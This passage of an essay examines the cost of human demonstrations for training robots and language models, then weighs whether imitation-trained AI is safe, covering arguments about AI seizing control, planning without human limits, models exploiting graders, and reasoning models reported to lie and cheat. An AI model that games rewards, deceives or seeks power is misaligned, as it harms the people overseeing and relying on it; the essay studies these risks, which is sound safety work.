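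The figure is more a warning than a forecast, because it assumes that companies won't collect data any faster and that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs of reading. Goldberg expected the gap to close sooner if working robots recorded what they did. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Customers who want packages sorted pay for these recordings, much as newspapers once paid for translations. But the recordings show only one kind of work, and robots have to be useful before anyone will pay for them. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026).

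### Learning in simulation instead

A robot could also learn by trial and error in a simulator, which would support premise 4 of the objection, that rival methods need far fewer human examples. This works well for walking. Understanding AI reports that nearly every maker of humanoid robots now teaches them to walk this way, and the company Figure obtained years of simulated practice in a few hours.

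Handling objects is harder, partly because a robot that starts with random movements, like a language model without pretraining, may never earn a reward. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot could not learn to hammer a nail when rewarded only for finishing the job. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but gripped the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and hammered better.

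Simulators also get contact wrong. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and that friction depends on surface details too small to measure. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to make up for this with variety, generating 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated settings. Their model could then get a real robot to put an apple on a plate. They left cloth, rope and tightly fitting parts for future work. So premise 4 holds for walking, but the rival method has not yet replaced demonstrations for much of what people do with their hands.

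### The missing key presses

The web contains a great deal of video of people using their hands. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of all kinds. But a video doesn't record actions as commands that a machine could copy.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI solved this problem for the computer game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). Players had posted huge numbers of videos of their games, but without a record of the keys they pressed. The researchers paid contractors to play while a program recorded the screen, key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to work out the actions from the video. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and trained a second model on the result to imitate the players.

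This saves money because labelling an action is much easier than choosing one. An imitator has to predict the action at time t from the frames up to that point:

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The labelling model can also look at what happened afterwards, up to the last frame T:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

If the view swings left in the next frame, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left, but predicting that movement in advance means guessing what the player wanted to look at. The labelling model got 90.6% of key presses right, and Baker and colleagues found that learning to label took about a hundredth as much data as learning to imitate.

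The imitator learned to cut down trees, make wooden planks and occasionally make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It made 0.19 tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Contractors provided 420 hours of house-building demonstrations for about $8,000. After further training on these, the imitator made 213 times as many tables and began making stone tools.

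The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller version of the model to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player over 20 minutes. A model that started from scratch earned almost no reward. A model that had first imitated the web videos, and then a selection of them showing the start of a game, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. People given the same goal made one in 12%.

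The contractors earned $20 an hour, so the recordings for the labelling model cost about $40,000. Tests suggested that 100 hours, or $2,000, would have been nearly as good. Paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. Training the imitator took nine days on 720 chips, which comes to about $310,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The method therefore made human labour a small expense, when it would otherwise have been the largest.

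### Cameras on people's heads

Minecraft is unusually well suited to learning from video. The video shows exactly what the player saw, and the model uses the same keyboard and mouse. A cooking video usually shows the cook from across the kitchen, and a robot doesn't have the cook's hands. Goldberg thought nobody would be able to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

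Robotics companies have mostly avoided the problem by paying for better video. Workers wear cameras or sensors while doing ordinary tasks, so the recordings show what they saw and often track their hands. This takes much less equipment than teleoperation.

The company Generalist collected data on this scale early. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". It describes a dataset of 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. By April 2026, Generalist had over half a million hours. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, its workers wear pincers that record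 small movements and visual information.

Others have followed. The largest total, more than 1 million hours, is the company Maniformer's own figure, reported in City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* (2026). In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a robot model trained mainly on video from cameras that people wore on their heads at work, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Collections of robots' own movements are much smaller. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes more than a million robot recordings, covering only 217 tasks.

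| Collection | Size | How people made it |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open set of robot demonstrations by September 2026 | 3,500 hours | Recording robots as they did tasks |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation | 23,500 hours | Steering robots remotely |
| GR00T 2, grippers | 10,184 hours | Working with hand-held grippers |
| GR00T 2, video | 402,730 hours | Wearing head cameras at work |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours | Wearing recording devices |
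| Maniformer | over 1 million hours | Wearing recording devices |

Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's motor commands, so most of these hours would not count towards his total. The 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or about 2.7 years, would count.

Video from a camera on a worker's head falls between a found demonstration and one made to order. The worker may be doing a job that someone else needs done, but a developer has to arrange and pay for the recording. This costs least when an employer is already paying the wages. At the other extreme, the startup Shift offered to clean New Yorkers' apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners and sell the recordings.

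### How well the recordings transfer

GEN-1, Generalist's model of April 2026, was pretrained without robot data, then trained on about one hour of it for each task. On the tasks Generalist compared, including folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average. Its predecessor, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining 19%. The gap between the two GEN-0 figures is the best evidence that the pretraining recordings helped, because GEN-1 also had better training methods. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on some other tasks it tried.

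NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised.

| Demonstrations of the task on the robot | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. But Infobae notes that NVIDIA picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations. The 95% therefore doesn't indicate how well the model would do on a randomly chosen task. The model also has no sense of touch and can miss small errors, such as a half-turned screw.

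The Russian report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes a more useful test, which varied the amount of human video in the training data. A two-handed robot succeeded in 50% of its attempts when trained without any of the human video and in 70% when trained with all of it. After training on video of people doing laboratory procedures, filmed by cameras on their heads and wrists, a robot succeeded at four laboratory tasks without any teleoperated demonstrations of them.

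These results partly repeat the one from Minecraft, with a large amount of video of people again reducing the need for more expensive recordings. NVIDIA used 17 hours of head-camera video for each hour of teleoperation, while OpenAI used 36 hours of web video for each labelled hour of Minecraft. But the Minecraft videos were free, and robotics companies have had to organise most of theirs. Not all robot models rely heavily on this kind of video. First-person human video made up only 6% of the pretraining data for *Qwen-VLA* (2026).

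The robot results also change how the cost of demonstrations grows with the number of tasks. If each of RT-1's 13 robots had a full-time operator at $30 an hour, the wages came to about $1.1 million, or $1,500 per instruction. At the same wage, NVIDIA's 436,000 hours would cost $13 million, but each further task would need only about $1.50 of an operator's time. NVIDIA's approach would therefore become cheaper after about 9,000 tasks. This comparison leaves out the cost of robots and computing, and it assumes that five demonstrations are always enough for a new task, which they surely aren't. Still, premise 3, about how the price of examples grows, looks weaker, even though people had to make nearly all the examples. Much of the benefit of web text seems to come from training on a broad collection before learning a particular task, and a company can buy such a collection if it has to.

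### Office work

Computer work is more like Minecraft than like folding shirts, because a program can use the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a person, and recording what the person does needs only software. Baker and colleagues named computer work as a natural next use for their method. They noted that tasks such as booking flights or using Photoshop can be very hard to learn by trial and error and have no large public collection of recorded actions.

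Office work is harder than Minecraft in one respect, because few people publish recordings of whole work sessions. Minecraft players publish whole games because other people enjoy watching them, but few people would watch an accountant reconcile two ledgers for six hours, and the accountant's clients would object to having their records made public. Tutorials show which menu to open, but seldom how someone decided what to put in the spreadsheet.

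Other professional work has the same problem. A published contract demonstrates how contracts are worded, but it doesn't show what the lawyer asked the client, which precedents she looked up, or which clause she deleted after a phone call. A model trained on contracts may learn to write one that reads well without learning how to find out what a client needs.

Developers can fill the gap by paying a specialist for demonstrations, feedback on a model's attempts, or practice tasks with graders. A grader may be a program that checks the answer or a list of criteria for another model to apply. The table compares the three using invented numbers, for a specialist who earns $200 an hour.

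| Purchase | Hours each | Cost of 10,000 | Can later models use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 5 | $10 million | Yes |
| Feedback on one attempt | 1 | $2 million | Only partly, since they will make different attempts |
| Practice task with a grader | 3 | $6 million | Yes, for any number of attempts |

A practice task can be worth more than a demonstration that costs the same. The developer pays a specialist to define a good result for the task, and that payment is a cost of reinforcement learning, not imitation. Counting all payments to specialists as the cost of demonstrations would make the cost objection to imitation look stronger than it is.

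How well criteria work, though, depends on the model that applies them. For example, a list for judging a legal brief might require it to cite the leading case, and a model in training could learn to cite the case without using it properly.

### Saving on feedback

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of judgements needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. The standard method they used for comparison collects all the choices before training begins, using answers written by the original model. Their method updates the language model after every 64 choices, along with a second model that predicts the choices. The second model also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which the program uses to decide which answers to compare.

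The new method did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the standard one did with 200,000. If each choice took ten minutes at $30 an hour, the cost would fall from $1 million to less than $100,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would match a billion under the standard method, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments. A larger model trained on real human feedback replaced people in both making the choices and judging the final results, so the method may have learned that model's preferences more efficiently than it would learn people's.

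In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two kinds of work that only a few people can judge well: planning the first experiment for an AI safety project and writing short stories. The expert, again played by a stronger model, gave a score and wrote out its reasons. A weaker model learned to grade in the same way and supervised the training. When the trained model began to exploit the grader's mistakes, or after a fixed interval, the expert judged some new work and the researchers corrected the grader.

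Success was measured as a share of the improvement gained when the expert judged everything, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements.

| How the weaker model learned to grade | Experiment plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the expert's judgements | 39% | 8% |
| Written criteria in its prompt | about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's reasons and scores | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80% with 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer |

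Criteria alone did not help with the experiment plans, which is a reason to be cautious about using them in place of an expert. Graders that learned from the expert's scores without the reasons were much easier for the model in training to exploit. Choosing which work to show the expert made no difference to how well the criteria worked, although a similar idea is central to Asghari and colleagues' method.

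For scarce experts, time may matter more than money. If a judgement takes half an hour, 100,000 judgements take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Ten qualified people would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date. With a tenth as many judgements, they would need three months. But both methods start from models that can already make a reasonable attempt, so they reduce the cost of improving a skill learned in pretraining but don't show how to teach a new one.

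### Compared with the cost of computing

Whether these sums are an obstacle depends on the developer's other costs. A training run of Grok 4's estimated size would cost about $700 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The table compares some possible purchases with that figure, assuming wages of $30 an hour for manual work and $200 an hour for specialists.

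| Purchase | Cost | Compared with the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 practice tasks with graders, 3 hours each | $6 million | 1% |
| 1 million hours of recorded manual work | $30 million | 4% |
| 100,000 specialist demonstrations, 5 hours each | $100 million | 14% |
| 10,000 specialist demonstrations, a month each | $320 million | 46% |
| 100,000 years of recorded manual work | $26 billion | 38 times as much |

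The first three are ordinary expenses for a company that can afford the training run. But ten thousand month-long demonstrations would cost nearly half as much as the computing, and ten thousand may not be many if they have to cover every profession. The original objection still largely applies to these longer demonstrations, unless models can complete long projects by combining skills they learned on shorter ones.

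The last row shows what the objection would have predicted for robots if they needed as much experience as Goldberg's comparison implies. GEN-1 and GR00T 2 both trained on less than a thousandth of that amount, and their results suggest that short tasks need far less. Nobody has shown that a robot could learn to take over a plumber's job with so little.

A university laboratory could not afford most of these purchases, but it may not need them. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of its video under a licence that allows commercial use. Paxton (2026) reports in *Ep#102* that Lightwheel, a company that collects such data, has released another 100,000 hours. Somebody had to pay for these recordings first, but they are now as free to anyone training a robot as web text was.

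## Whether models trained on web text are the human imitators once proposed

Web text gave developers a huge supply of free human examples, but the writers who proposed imitation for the sake of safety wanted examples from people the system's builders trusted, so that it would do what those people would do in its place. Like the imitator Cohen described in 2019, a model pretrained on web text learns by predicting what people did, but the two differ in almost every other respect.

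| | Cohen's proposed imitator | Language model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour it learns | A household of happy people who earnestly follow instructions | A vast number of authors, mostly unknown to the developer |
| What the record contains | Every keystroke, and what the people saw in between | Mostly finished text |
| What happens when it is unsure | The household acts, and the system learns from that | The model produces something anyway |
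| Later training | Only on more recordings of the household | Feedback and reinforcement learning |

Like the published contracts in the previous section, finished text leaves out most of the work that produced it. A model trained only on published proofs learns to write like someone who has already worked out the whole proof.

Authors also know things their readers don't. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano recognised that a person may have information the AI lacks, and suggested that the AI could use the information it does have to predict what the person would do. This works for prediction but can produce odd behaviour. Suppose that in 60% of cases where a certain rash is described online, a doctor who has examined the patient then states that it is shingles. A good predictor will say it is shingles 60% of the time, as firmly as the doctors did, without having examined anyone.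 A trustworthy doctor who had only the description would ask to see the rash.

### Which proposals cheap text helps

Web text helps most when a proposal requires learning about people in general and then about a particular person. Christiano's copycat, which predicts what its user would do and then does it, could start from a pretrained model and use recordings of the user only to learn how that user differs from other people. The household in Cohen's proposal could also have the prediction program he wanted to give it.

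Web text also made a new kind of proposal practical. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors of the world and look for safe ways to use them by choosing the text they continue. A user who wants careful medical advice might supply the opening of a page that a careful specialist would write. This makes such an author more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If specialists write 1% of medical pages, and the words "reviewed by a doctor" are 50 times as common on their pages as on others, a page with those words still has only about a 34% chance of being written by a specialist. Hubinger and colleagues saw significant opportunities in this approach, along with "potentially fatal safety problems".

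Web text helps much less with proposals that depend on a guarantee. Taylor and colleagues wanted statistical assurance that the system would eventually answer reliably as one trusted person would. A theorem published in 2022 provides something similar for an imitator that can consult its demonstrator. The imitator underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. Suppose one plausible model of a person predicts that she answers a certain email 90% of the time and deletes it 10% of the time, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator could take the lower figure for each action, answering with probability 60%, deleting with probability 10%, and asking her with probability 30%. Because it never overestimates an action's probability, events that would have been unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely. The requests for help also soon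 become rare. But the method requires a demonstrator who can be asked, and a model trained on old forum posts can't consult the people who wrote them.

### What no human has ever done

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who expects the opposite result should have to justify every step of their reasoning.

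They answer six arguments against this view, including one from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger expected that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations would learn only roughly how people plan. People plan only so far ahead and have limited wants. A model might learn the planning without these limits, because "achieve the goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a person would", and unlimited planning could lead it to seize resources to make sure it succeeds.

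Cohen and Hutter reply that these rules predict different actions, and the data show what people do. Suppose a predictor at first considers unlimited planning 1,000 times as likely as human planning because it is simpler, but each recorded action is twice as likely under human planning. After 10 actions the two explanations are about equally likely, and after 40 the odds against unlimited planning are about a billion to one. Cohen and Hutter also think a predictor would reject the mixed explanation that people plan without limits only in a few special situations, because it is needlessly complicated.

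This is a good answer if the recorded actions distinguish the two kinds of planning. Cohen and Hutter think the actions always will, since even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't try to take over the world to get it right. But Krueger was picturing a neural network, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. That is a reason not to let a partly trained imitator act, but it doesn't show that a fully trained one would be dangerous.

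### Restraint or lack of opportunity

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that ability. An imitator might copy people accurately and still seize control once it could.

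Another participant answered that wealth brings diminishing returns, so most people with $10 million would not take great risks to get $10 trillion. The participant added that people gain power gradually, and that there would be many imitators, none of which would suddenly become all-powerful. Matthew thought people gain power slowly because they are unable to gain it faster, not because they don't want to. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could keep and spend it.

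His objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. He too was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to die out, though he called this an extrapolation beyond anyone's experience. But a tyranny that left everyone alive would still be a disaster, and an accurate copy of the wrong person might seek one. Cohen's original scheme reduced this risk by choosing whom to copy. Web text includes the writing of people who would seize power, and what people write about power is often fiction or speculation.

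Matthew thought imitators would probably be safe because they would not become powerful enough for the problem to arise. He considered this a poor long-term guarantee, since one can make almost any AI safe by keeping it weak.

### Predicting people and being like them

In 2023 Yudkowsky questioned whether language models are imitators. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "15,347, 103, 149". The writer could choose the two primes and multiply them. The product comes first in the line, so a model must factor it to predict the rest reliably, and factoring large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist reports an experiment's results after doing it, whereas a model must predict them from the description of the method.

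A subtler example is an actress who can guess which mistakes a man would make, and so can play him convincingly without being as prone to mistakes herself. Yudkowsky concluded that the task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it came to think like people. He did not claim that the models of the time had reached this level.

His claim about the task is correct. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey from the same month, likewise states that human performance on a task is not an upper bound on what a language model can do, and that a model need not express the values in web text.

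It is less clear whether real models approach the limit of the task. One reply to Yudkowsky uses the example of a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code, yet a program can win a third of the time by playing at random, which is not impressive. Another reply is that a model has limited computing power. Reasoning as a person does may be the least computationally demanding way to predict that person's systematic mistakes, and trying to predict random ones mostly wastes computation. People face open-ended prediction tasks too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, which is close to how a language model learns. If that theory is right, being trained to predict does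 not by itself make a mind alien.

A third reply proposes a test of how much a model depends on human reasoning. The model is asked to predict how a news story will end, either directly or by continuing the thoughts of a person working it out step by step. If continuing the person's thoughts gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. If direct prediction does better, the model has learned something about news that people don't put into words. The author expected each method to be better in some ways.

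Whether a system reasons as people do matters most for safety in situations unlike its training text. A system that does is more likely to react to something new as people would, while one that produces the same words by a different process could match people throughout its training text and then behave differently from them elsewhere.

### Accurate enough to be safe

In 2019 Dai wrote that an AI imitating a person would need specific, expensive data to be as safe as that person. Free web text removes the expense of data for imitating ordinary writing, but more text of the same kind may not make a model accurate in the situations that matter for safety.

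The usual measure of a model's accuracy is its average loss, which rare situations barely affect. Suppose that one token in 10 million records a decision by somebody who could gain great power without being caught, and that a model gives the true choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000 when that probability should be close to 1. The error adds 10 to the loss on that token but only 0.000001 to the average. By the earlier estimate, doubling a training set of 15 trillion tokens would lower the average loss by a little under 0.01, roughly 10,000 times the effect of this error. A developer could therefore make the model much better at predicting text overall without finding out whether it had improved at predicting these decisions.

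More specific data would help, but it is hard to get at any price. Researchers can pay people to play games in which they might cheat, but can't give those people control of a country to see what they do. So Dai's claim about specific data still holds, although the accuracy needed depends on how much power people give the system.

### Learning over months and years

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a faithful copy of someone's current behaviour might also be much less capable than the person, because people keep learning. A 15-year-old can become a world expert by 35, and no set of notes given to them at 15 would replace those 20 years of learning.

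In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a program that is learning the video game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and changes its parameters, or weights, over a million steps. The transformer's own weights stop changing once its training ends, so to keep imitating the program's improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million further changes with fixed weights. An ideal predictor that tried every possible computer program could find the learning algorithm and run it, but no real computer could run that predictor.

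By the same reasoning, Byrnes thinks language models can imitate Joe today or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate his learning in between when the subject is new. He argues that if a model's training text contained no linear algebra, putting a textbook in its prompt would not let it develop the subject further, because it would have to make sense of the textbook again for each token it writes, in a fixed number of processing steps.

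One commenter replied that a model can write itself explanations that make the ideas easier to use in later tokens, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach it to do this well. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook. Another commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have implied that no model could do tasks that take experts eight hours. Byrnes thinks such tasks require little new learning from a system that has already read billions of lines of code. He said nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, which would be a better test than either analogy.

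Byrnes expects somebody to invent a way for machines to learn continually, but he thinks it will involve an algorithm that keeps updating the weights towards an objective other than imitation. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), so current models learn nothing lasting from their conversations. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that much of the work on continual learning instead tries to manage what goes into the prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

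A solution could bring back the danger that imitation was supposed to avoid. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trial and error to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them, and the fact that it began by imitating people is no longer a reason to trust it.

Byrnes was arguing with Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relies on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. Wyeth replied that an imitator could learn to learn as people do. Imitation would remain the only training objective, but training would also give the system a way of updating itself, chosen to make its behaviour match a person's over long periods. Wyeth granted that this requires starting with a good method of continual learning, and that the imitator might learn less well than that method could. Byrnes agreed that imitation could in principle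 select the right learner from a family of possible ones, if researchers already had a family that included the human way of learning. They disagree largely about whether anyone will find such a family, and whether they will find it before somebody builds a more dangerous learner.

Wyeth's approach would also mean paying for demonstrations again, because it would need records of people learning over months, and web text contains few. Byrnes imagines a thousand people who each study category theory for a month and keep a diary. At 160 hours each and the $30 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost $4.8 million for one subject. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he expects a model trained on the diaries to learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar field.

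### After reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They see a serious threat in systems trained, by reinforcement learning or other methods, to plan over the long term and be as competent as possible. Most language models in use have been through both kinds of training, so their safety depends partly on how closely they still imitate people.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's skilled behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with rough guesses about a difficult proof. An untrained model might write a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that has also had reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%, which is a little less than 99% but still supports his view that most of the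 skill comes from imitation.

A small share of the improvement can still include a large change in rare behaviour. Developers sometimes limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, pretrained model)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the pretrained model would take some ruthless action once in a billion attempts, and the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for everything else. With β at 0.1, training raises the action's probability to about 1 in 45,000. With β at 0.05, the probability becomes about one in three. So a penalty that keeps the model close to the human record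 on average may not stop it from doing things people almost never do, if the reward for them is high enough.

Different kinds of reinforcement learning also reward different things. Byrnes reasons that training on human feedback mostly removes incoherent or unpleasant behaviour. It can't distinguish a model that is really well behaved from one that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise, so the ratio between the two stays about the same, and web text makes that ratio favourable. Rewards for completing a task, by contrast, favour whatever works, including cheating. He cites users' reports that 2025's reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models. He accepts that some of this came from faulty training tasks that developers could fix, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the lying and cheating.

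*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, concludes that imitation will not remain the main source of ability. It argues that if language models keep depending on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, researchers will turn to another method. Otherwise, somebody will train the models to pursue results so effectively that the influence of human text fades. It predicts a ruthless system by default in both cases.

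A commenter objected that reinforcement learning was a growing share of training, so earlier evidence about where models get their abilities might soon stop being relevant. The commenter also thought an optimist could reply that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it gets better at achieving them. That is possible, but Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't support it, since a system rewarded for results is no longer being trained to be indistinguishable from a person.

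They advise regulators to treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents. A model that first learned from web text and then from millions of scored attempts doesn't fit neatly into either category. A regulator would learn more about such a model from what its later training rewarded, and how strongly, than from its having begun as an imitator.
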